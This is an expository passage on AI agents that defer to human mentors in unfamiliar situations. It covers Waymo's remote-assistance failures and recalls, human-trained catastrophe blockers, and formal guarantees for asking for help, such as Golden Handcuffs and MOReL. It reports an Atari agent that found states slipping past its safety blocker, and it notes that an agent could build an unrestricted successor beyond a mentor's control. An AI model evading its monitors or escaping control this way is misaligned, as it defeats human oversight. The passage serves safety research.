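A better place to wait would also have helped. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a "minimal risk condition" from one that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. Waymo's letter says that a car that loses contact with its helpers can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. That fallback does not necessarily cover slow answers, which left some cars standing at intersections during the blackout. Smith also noticed robotaxis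 blocking other robotaxis. He speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than the shortage of helpers would explain.

Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the company can now inform its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars don't have to ask for help at traffic lights that have lost power.

### When the cars went ahead

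Eleven months later, the concern was that Waymo's cars had kept going when they should have held back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company filed two recalls on November 19, 2026, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars.

One Waymo recall concerned closed freeway lanes. The company recorded eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the problem, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes three days later. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but California's vehicle regulator banned the freeway service, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the repeated entries into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips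 nationwide.

In a different kind of incident, another car tried to pass police who were weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that no simple traffic rule covers this, but most drivers who had never seen it would slow down and stay behind the police.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a July report on an earlier recall, says that cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognize the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If a car does not recognize the zone, nothing triggers a fallback, so the choice of fallback makes no difference. If it swerves into the zone to avoid something else, its caution has exposed it to a new danger.

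Until the company has a better remedy, the ban on freeway trips acts as a very coarse gate. It needs no detector beyond a map, but it blocks all the freeway trips that would have gone well.

The other recall concerned intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story, says the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

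NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar earlier fault, in which cars stopped correctly for a school bus but set off again before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. In both cases, stopping was a suitable fallback, but the car left it too early. The car needs positive evidence that the reason for stopping has passed, because an officer who disappears behind a truck has not given permission to go.

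Waymo says its cars request help when a situation is ambiguous, but it doesn't say that they measure distance from training data. These events are therefore evidence about deferring in general, not about novelty scores. They also don't show that the changes after the blackout made the cars reckless, since the later incidents involved freeways and police directions rather than dark traffic lights. But they do show why asking for help more often or less often isn't a general solution to either problem. Waymo would need many more helpers if its cars asked at every set of cones, and the cars would have to interpret police roadblocks by themselves if they never asked.

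### Learning from the answers

Each answer can make a later question unnecessary. If the owner tells the coffee robot that the new tablecloth is fine, the robot should not have to ask again tomorrow.

The quickest way to use an approval is to add the approved state to the detector's reference data. Feng and colleagues did something similar, using 20 examples to greatly reduce false alarms on Swahili conversations. How much an approval affects similar states depends on how the detector scores unfamiliarity. If it uses the distance to the k nearest neighbours, a single approval is enough to make similar states count as familiar when k is 1, but changes almost nothing when k is 50.

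With Mahalanobis distance, approvals increase the variation that counts as normal. In the earlier example, a lighting value of 2 had a distance of 4, well above the threshold of about 2.45. If the detector's original data held 1,000 examples, about 100 approved states with that lighting would bring the distance below the threshold. After that, the lighting would no longer trigger an alarm by itself, whatever the robot was doing.

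New reference data changes only the gate. If the mentor shows the agent a better action, engineers can also retrain the policy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarizes several ways to do this. In DAgger, an expert provides the right action for states that the learner reached through its own behaviour. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, which is useful when people can recognize a mistake but can't demonstrate an ideal correction. *UniIntervene++* itself trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with human takeover as a fallback. As the policy and the gate learn, the agent should need less help, and requests for help provably become rare under certain assumptions.

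### A blocker trained on human interventions

Another option is to train a classifier to imitate the person who intervenes. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, did this in an early attempt to let agents learn Atari games without a single catastrophe. Their method has three steps:

1. A person watches a new agent play a slowed-down version of the game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
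2. The researchers train a classifier, called the Blocker, on the recorded states, actions and human decisions. They choose a threshold meant to let no catastrophe through, even if the Blocker also stops some harmless actions.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person and stays in place while the agent continues to learn at normal speed.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues defined one for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, and shooting the agent's own barriers in *Space Invaders*. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents with the Blocker caused none in either and still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

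Punishing agents without blocking them did not work as well. In *Pong*, the punished agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone most of the time but never stopped entering it. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues examined the agent that had a Blocker, and concluded that agents keep forgetting how bad the zone is. Even after the blocked agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3. This is a good reason to keep a blocker in place after an agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophic actions.

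The method failed in *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Agents can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker failed to stop this because the position looked different from its training examples. The agent tried many actions at random, and the rewards reinforced the ones that got past the Blocker, without any plan to deceive it.

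Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. After retraining, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a large improvement but still far from zero. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005.

The bigger obstacle was human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. For *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have taken about 110 days of human labelling. The safer an agent already is, the longer people have to watch it to collect examples of what the Blocker should stop.

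The experiments also included only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. If the fatal mistake came much earlier, the person would need to understand the game well enough to anticipate it. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a related method in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a whole policy learned from human demonstrations. This could help when one substitute action is not enough.

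To save time, Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person could take a break while the agent stays in regions covered by the Blocker's training, and return when the agent approaches a new one. This would combine a Blocker for familiar harms with a novelty gate for everything else. They add that such a system must not miss any new kind of catastrophe. The detectors tested so far are not nearly reliable enough to guarantee that.

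### When approvals go wrong

A detector may extend a person's approval to cases that differ in important ways. If the owner lets the robot nudge a plastic vase aside, a detector that uses visual similarity may also accept nudging a glass one. Asking for a reason could help. Saunders and colleagues suggest recording explanations along with the labels, and "it's plastic" gives the robot much more information than "yes". But explanations take people longer to give.

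A message to a whole fleet applies one decision even more widely. This makes sense in a blackout, because all the dark traffic lights have the same cause. But police were directing traffic at some of San Francisco's intersections that day, and a car there should follow the officer instead of treating the intersection as a four-way stop. A citywide approval therefore needs an exception for such cases, and whoever writes the message has to think of it beforehand.

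People may also start approving by habit. If only 7% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example, a helper who approves everything is right 93% of the time but lets every real hazard through, so the gate prevents no harm. If a more careful helper overlooks half of the real hazards, a gate with a recall of 80% prevents only 40% of the harm. The wrong answer about the school bus is not evidence of habitual approval, since its cause is still unknown and one case can't establish a habit. The *Road Runner* labels are better evidence that small human errors matter, because the researchers who designed the experiment made the labels themselves.

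A wrong answer to a request for help that releases one action can cause harm once, but if engineers add that answer to the reference data, the gate may allow every similar action without another request. It is therefore safer to let an answer release a single action immediately, but to review the answer before adding it to the reference data.

Outsiders can't tell how common any of these problems are with robotaxis. All seven companies that the senator's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars receive human help. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests isn't very informative, because its cars resolve most of them alone, and that requests per mile have fallen. The first point is fair, and more useful figures would be how many questions each helper answers per hour, how long cars wait at the busiest times and how often the answers are wrong. A company could measure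 the error rate by mixing in recorded scenes for which it already knows the right answer.

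## What can be proved about agents that defer in unfamiliar states

A gate that passes every test can still let through an irreversible mistake. Some researchers have therefore looked for proofs that an agent that defers in unfamiliar states will avoid such mistakes without having to ask for help forever. They have found several, but each depends heavily on an assumption.

### Heaven or Hell

In what Plaut calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state where it earns 0 forever. The agent can't leave either state once it gets there.

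Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the two actions. If it takes the left one with probability p, it ends up in Hell with probability p in a world where the left action leads there, and with probability 1 − p in a world where the other action does. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, whatever p is. A better learning algorithm would not help, for the same reason it would not help the coffee robot with its first vase.

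Most learning theory assumes that agents can recover from any mistake, for example because someone resets them at regular intervals. An agent that cannot recover needs a source of information other than trial and error.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, gave an early formal model of a learner that must recognize when it doesn't know the answer. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the true output, sometimes with noise. The limit on how many times it may answer "I don't know" depends on ε, δ and the difficulty of the problem.

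One example is a bar with n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict fights without being told who these two people are. With 20 customers, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit what has happened so far. If they all give the same prediction for tonight's group, it makes that prediction. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", watches what happens and crosses off at least one pair, so it says "I don't know" at most 379 times. A learner that made predictions only for groups it had already seen might have to say it for each of the 2²⁰ possible groups, more than a million.

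The learner can therefore make a prediction for a group that has never met before. It defers when the remaining hypotheses disagree, whether or not the situation is familiar. A coffee robot built this way would ignore a new counter colour if the same movement were right under every remaining hypothesis about its task, but it would ask about the vase.

The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is on the learner's list of candidates, and a learner that may never be wrong can have to say "I don't know" very often. Consider rules of the form "the action is safe only if conditions A, C and F all hold", with n conditions to choose from. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with about a million "I don't know"s. Noise increases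 the number of observations needed. To estimate a single probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the learner needs up to 738 observations.

In the model, answering "I don't know" is also harmless. Li, Littman and Walsh designed it for agents that explore unknown states to learn about them. If visiting an unknown state could be fatal, someone else has to supply the answer.

### Reusing a mentor's answers

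*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help. The agent receives T inputs, one at a time. For each input x_t, it either chooses an action y_t itself or asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor would take. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

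The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own:

R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, πᵐ(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Here πᵐ is the mentor's policy, and each product runs over all T steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, which is realistic, since a driver who gets home safely does not find out whether the risk of a crash was one in a thousand or one in a million.

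To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent must be able to reuse them in similar states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call this assumption local generalization:

|μ_t(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ_t(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

In this formula, x is the current state, x′ is another state, and L is a constant. The left side is the difference in safety, in state x, between taking the mentor's action for x and taking the mentor's action for x′. If L is 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, taking the action for x′ instead changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

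This assumption restricts the measure of distance as well as the world. Suppose the mentor would nudge a plastic vase aside but leave a glass one alone, because a nudge would certainly break the glass. Treating the glass vase like the plastic one changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 to 0, so the two states must be at least 1/L apart, or 10 units if L is 0.1. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to place the two spots far apart.

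The theorems therefore assume, rather than prove, that dangerous states look unfamiliar. Specifically, they assume a measure of distance under which an old answer becomes dangerous only in states far from the one it was given for.

### When the mentor's answers have no pattern

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even with local generalization, an agent's worst-case expected regret tends to 1 if its questions become rare as T grows. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

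In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The proof divides this range into many short sections and assigns each one a correct action out of two, as if by a coin flip, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent predict the correct action in any other. The wrong action is slightly risky in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges, so the risk never jumps and local generalization holds.

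For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections have no answer, and the agent can only guess in them. It will be wrong in about 450,000 steps, each with an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

The agent fails here because it cannot learn the mentor's policy from a limited number of answers. For their positive result, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the standard setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic.

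One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which rules in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c", it is 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one. A finite VC dimension is enough for the proof if the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in small regions. For arbitrary inputs, the proof needs the stricter condition of a finite Littlestone dimension.

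The algorithm combines ordinary learning with a novelty gate:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. In a new state, it picks a policy, usually at random according to the weights, and checks which action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that same action.
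4. If that state is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks for help and records the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Because of the third step, the gate depends on both the state and the action. If the mentor has only ever lifted objects on a certain counter, the agent will ask before pushing one there, no matter how familiar the counter is. Most of the novelty scores described earlier would allow the push.

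The weights limit how often the agent chooses the wrong action, and the distance check limits the harm each time to L times the threshold. The regret is at most roughly the product of these two limits. The algorithm uses a smaller threshold for larger T, and both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help tend to zero as T grows. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, though, so an agent with a reckless mentor may learn to be reckless.

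### Irreversible environments without resets

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might never get anything done. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to environments where the agent also has to earn rewards, its actions can have permanent effects, and nobody resets it. The mentor and the agent start in the same state, and each acts for T steps. The regret is the difference between their expected total rewards:

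regret = E[Σ r(s_tᵐ, πᵐ(s_tᵐ))] − E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)]

The mentor reaches the states s_tᵐ, and the agent reaches the states s_t. Some earlier work compared an agent only with what was still possible from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because no action there would earn more. Under the new definition, its regret is T − 1.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues split the regret into one part for ending up in worse states than the mentor and another for choosing worse actions in those states. They apply local generalization to the environment's transitions, so that following the mentor's answer from a nearby state leads to nearly the same next states as the mentor's own action. The agent's path then stays statistically close to the mentor's. The regret is at most T + 1 times a total that shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the average regret per step tends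 to zero. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent has no earlier answers to compare with, so it asks the mentor, who shows it the way to Heaven.

The researchers believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets. Earlier results of this kind covered only finite sets of states, where an agent could eventually ask about every state.

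However, the agent may become self-sufficient extremely slowly. If a state has n dimensions, the theorem limits the share of steps with questions to roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of a million steps with questions | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 1,024 | 99% | 10²⁰⁵⁰ |

The number of dimensions in the last row matches the number of features in SwinV2-B, the image model described earlier. The question counts are upper limits, and a real agent might need to ask far fewer. The agent in the theorem starts with no data, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could improve the bounds considerably. They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it requires a lot of computation.

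The theorem also requires the agent to measure distances perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect OOD detector. Real distance scores often rate new objects as familiar, as the tests on images showed. The agent would then act without asking, and the limit on the harm from a mistake would no longer hold. The theorem does not establish how safe the agent remains when the distances are slightly wrong.

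### Acting without a mentor

Plaut also describes a 2026 theorem, proved with Liaw, for agents that cannot ask for help. At each step, the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which earns a reward of 0. Following the policy earns a positive reward in a fully familiar state but may earn a very negative reward in a very unfamiliar one. The agent knows how unfamiliar each state is but not how well its policy works there, and it can find out only by acting.

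Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward changes gradually with distance. Suppose acting in a fully familiar state gives a reward of 1, and the reward can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. The agent cannot lose anything by acting within a distance of 0.5 of that state, and at 0.6 it can lose at most 0.2. It can therefore try states just outside the safe region and learn which kinds of novelty its policy can handle. It always abstains in states that are too unfamiliar. With more time, it can explore a larger region, and its average loss compared with the best possible policy tends to zero.

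An advantage of this result is that the agent can learn to stop avoiding harmless unfamiliar states. But it requires states to arrive independently of one another and of the agent's actions. It also excludes situations where a small change can abruptly make the outcome much worse, such as when a vase wobbling at the edge of a counter would fall if moved one more centimetre.

### How Golden Handcuffs work

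Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do without a measure of distance. Their agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number.
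2. The agent calculates V, the average future reward it expects if it acts as well as it can. Earlier rewards count for more.
3. If V is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
4. At occasional random times, a mentor takes over for a longer period, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried. The chance of this starting at step t is t^(−1/3).
5. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

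An agent that is used to rewards near the top of the range has little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose. Suppose it gives probability p to a future in which every reward is −L. In any other future, the average is at most 1, so

V ≤ (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − p(L + 1)

So V must be −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). A probability of 0.2% is enough to bring in the mentor if L is 999, and one in a million is enough if L is 1,999,999. A larger L makes the agent more cautious, much as a higher penalty for harm does in Chow's rule.

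### Novelty as a short description

The agent has never received a reward of −L, but its experience cannot rule that reward out. A world could be identical to the real one until the first vase breaks, with every reward after that equal to −L. Until a vase breaks, both worlds produce the same observations, so no evidence can count against the hypothetical one. Its weight relative to the real world depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe when the rewards change.

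Ebtekar and Cohen therefore measure a moment's novelty by its stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment. A shorter program means higher novelty, because the moment stands out from everything before it. A program that halts when the first vase breaks can be fairly short, but one that halts at the 48,317th cup of coffee generally has to contain that number, which makes it longer.

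They also define a stopping probability, M(h), as the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the end of history h. Short programs contribute most to this chance, so novel moments have a high M. The safety theorem has two parts, with C as a fixed constant:

- If M(h) ≥ C/(L + 1), then V ≤ −1 and a mentor acts.
- If the agent itself takes an action a after history h, then M(ha) < C/(L + 1).

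The second part prevents the agent from taking an action that would complete a sufficiently novel event. The gate therefore blocks the push that would break the vase, not just the actions that follow.

A corollary makes this more concrete. Let E be an event that a program can recognize from the history of actions, observations and rewards, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. With another constant, also called C, if

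L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent's own choices never cause E until a mentor has caused it. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. One value of L covers every event that is simple enough.

Complexity quickly becomes expensive. An event that takes 10 more bits to describe needs

2^(K(E) + 10 + C) = 2¹⁰ · 2^(K(E) + C)

so L has to be 1,024 times as large. Ten more characters of ordinary program text, at 8 bits each, would multiply the required L by 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. "A vase breaks" is a short phrase in English, but a program that recognizes a broken vase from camera images may be much longer. A harm with a complicated description may therefore fall outside the guarantee.

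Events become less novel when mentors cause them repeatedly. If the agent causes E itself and this is the nth time that E has happened, then

n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C)

where the logarithm has base 2. If the right side is 1,000, for example, the inequality first holds when n is 37. Mentors must therefore have caused the event at least 36 times before the agent can do it alone. This is a more cautious way to learn from examples than adding a single approved state to a detector's reference data.

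### What the agent can still achieve

The second main theorem concerns capability. It compares the value of the agent's future rewards, V_agent, with the value that the best mentor would achieve from the same point, V_mentor. For any ε above zero, as T grows,

E[number of steps t ≤ T with V_mentor − V_agent ≥ ε] / T^(2/3 + ε) → 0

The number of steps on which the agent falls clearly short of the best mentor therefore grows more slowly than T, so its share of all steps tends to zero. (The theorem counts only mentors that the agent chooses often enough.) Mentors also act on a vanishing share of steps. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected number of steps with V ≤ −1, over the agent's whole existence, is at most

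L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose weight, and w is the weight the agent initially gives to the true environment. If L is 999, γ is 0.99 and w is 2^(−100), the limit is about 6.9 million steps. That is a lot for a human mentor, but it is finite.

With a larger L, the agent also needs more steps before the bound guarantees a given average squared shortfall. For large T, the bound on the total squared shortfall is roughly proportional to L² · T^(2/3), so the bound on the average per step is roughly proportional to L²/T^(1/3). If the designers make L 1,024 times as large to cover events with 10 more bits, the agent needs 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) times as many steps for the bound to guarantee the same average. The agent might learn faster than the bound guarantees, but nobody has proved that it would.

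### Good surprises count as bad ones

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent does not distinguish good novel events from bad ones. The corollary does not require E to be harmful, so the rule that prevents the first broken vase also prevents the first useful result beyond the mentors' abilities. For example, suppose the mentors can make at most 60 cups of coffee an hour, and let E be the first hour with 100 cups. If L is large enough to cover E, the robot will never make 100 cups in an hour, even if it could do so safely.

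One proposal is to use more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. The agent could then achieve more, but someone would first have to solve the original safety problem for the mentors. The guarantee already depends on mentors never causing a bad event, even when they take over in a situation that others created.

The agent could also build a successor without the same restrictions. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

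### Planning for the worst plausible world

Golden Handcuffs simplify an earlier design by Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent also weighs many possible models of the world, but it gets its caution from planning for the worst plausible one. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen fraction, β. It then picks the policy that does best in whichever of these models is worst for that policy:

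policy = argmax over π of [min over the kept models ν of V_ν(π)]

Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. With β at 0.95, the agent keeps the first two, which add up to 96%. If moving a vase is disastrous only in the third model, the agent may move it. With β at 0.97, the agent also keeps the third model, and it will leave the vase alone if any other policy does better in the worst case.

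The agent asks its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the cautious policy, or when the cautious policy's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of asking tends to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. For an event E that the mentor has not yet caused, they also prove that

P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

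Here w is the initial weight of the true environment. The constant c is the relative weight of an imagined copy in which all rewards are zero once E happens. If c and w are each one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within 10^(−14) of 1.

In Golden Handcuffs, the required L does not depend on w, so a complicated environment does not weaken the safety guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how fast their agent learns and allow for several mentors. Cohen and Hutter note that, if w is small, a long initial period of mentor control could make the weight of the true environment quite large.

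Neither design limits the agent to imitation. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns a reward of 1, and "tails", which earns ½. For any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, and a simple enough program can identify the actions the mentor would never take, the agent will probably never take them either. The agent can therefore outdo the mentor by choosing better among the mentor's actions, but not by taking actions the mentor never would.

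### The halt state in MOReL

A related idea already works in practice in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses the data to build a model of the world, then trains the agent inside that model. Without a safeguard, the agent learns to exploit the model's mistakes in states the data did not cover.

Their safeguard is an imaginary state called HALT. A detector marks a combination of state and action as unknown unless the model's accuracy there is guaranteed. If the agent tries an unknown combination during training, the model moves it to HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a penalty of −κ at every step. The agent learns to avoid unknown combinations as a result. Because the safeguard acts during training rather than deployment, the agent needs no mentor, but nothing stops it if it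 meets something unfamiliar after release.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic model can exceed its value in the real world only by a small error, which depends on the accuracy of the model in the known region. They also limit how much reward the agent gives up compared with the best possible policy. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the loss is at most

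2R/(1 − γ) · E[γ^τ]

where R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor and τ is the time at which the best policy first does something unknown. If R is 1 and γ is 0.99, total values lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy stays within the known region for 500 steps, the agent loses at most 1.3. If it leaves after 10 steps, the limit is 181, which guarantees almost nothing.

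This quantifies how much capability an agent can lose through blocking. The loss is small when good behaviour rarely needs anything new, and can be very large when it needs something new immediately. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the same data can do much better, because the data lack the necessary information, as in Heaven or Hell.

In the practical version, Kidambi and colleagues train four models and mark a combination as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. This doesn't guarantee that the models are accurate for the other combinations, so the proof no longer strictly applies. MOReL still had the best result in 12 of 20 tests with simulated walking and running robots, compared with 5 for the next best method. Without the halt state, performance often improved at first and then collapsed after a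 few hundred training steps.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its type. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction, but ends the simulated run with no further reward instead of imposing a large penalty.

The performance of MOReL's agent depended heavily on which policy had collected its training data. The agent scored 3,663 at controlling a simulated four-legged robot when it learned from a partly trained policy's recordings, but only 1,001 when it learned from the same amount of data from a policy that moved at random.

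## Telling harmful novelty from benign novelty

Golden Handcuffs would stop the coffee robot both before it first breaks a vase and before its first unusually productive hour. To let an agent continue through harmless surprises, a gate has to respond to what the agent's action would do as well as how new the situation is.

*Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022), an article from the German research organization Fraunhofer, describes a robot that has learned to stack cubes. Someone then replaces one of the cubes with a larger cube or a sphere. Both look new, so a strict detector that uses camera images would flag both, although the robot can handle the larger cube but not the sphere. Fraunhofer calls the assumption behind such a detector "everything new is dangerous."

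Two more cases make the problem harder. In one, the cubes are the same as in training but the light is much brighter. In the other, the scene looks exactly as it did in training, but the owner now wants the cubes side by side instead of stacked. A good gate would let the robot stack the larger cube and usually let it work in bright light. It would stop the robot before it used the sphere or built a stack the owner no longer wants.

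### Checking whether the model is still right

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should reject the inputs a model gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar. They define the scope of a model f as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. A different network trained on the same data would have a different scope. An agent often has several acceptable actions, so its scope is the set of states in which the policy picks one of them.

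To show how scope differs from familiarity, Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 and measured a classifier's accuracy:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

These figures don't show a point at which the photographs become out-of-distribution. A gate that blocked every photograph at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for each mistake it prevented. At factor 4, the mistakes prevented would outnumber the correct answers discarded.

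Guérin and colleagues then examined what a perfect OOD detector would achieve, using 27 OOD datasets and two networks. They could simulate a perfect detector because they knew which source each image came from. The OOD images showed new classes, had changes such as blur or extra brightness, or contained small alterations designed to fool the network.

When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median case, because the network also made errors on familiar images. With the other two kinds of out-of-distribution data, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

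The 7% depends on how common the new inputs are. A network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If it is also given 10,000 images of new classes, it gets all of them wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 1,000 new images, the same detector catches 1,000 of 1,630 errors, or 61%. Familiar situations are probably more common for most agents than in these tests, so novelty detection could miss a larger share of their mistakes.

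The best novelty detector is also not necessarily the best error detector. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the one that caught the most errors, Outside-the-Box, did not stand out at detecting OOD inputs. It draws boxes around the features of training examples and rejects anything outside them. Leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified raised its average recall of errors slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while its average precision (the share of rejected inputs that were errors) stayed at about 0.68.

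Model scope is a better standard than novelty for judging monitors, but a monitor can't compute it during use. Checking whether f(x) equals Ω(x) requires the correct answer, and an agent that had the correct answer could act on it. Monitors therefore have to estimate the scope, usually with the same scores that researchers use to detect novelty. The scope can also change while the model and its inputs stay the same. For example, when the owner decides that the cubes should go side by side, Ω changes, and stacking is no longer correct.

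### Waiting for failures

Engineers can also measure how often the agent fails. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts new conditions as OOD only if the robot's expected cost there is higher than in training. The cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, and for a grasping task it is 0 if the robot lifts the object and 1 if it fails.

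Their training method produces a policy together with an upper limit, C̄, on its expected cost under training conditions. The limit holds with a probability the engineers choose. After n runs in new conditions, the detector raises an alarm if the average cost, C_new, is high enough:

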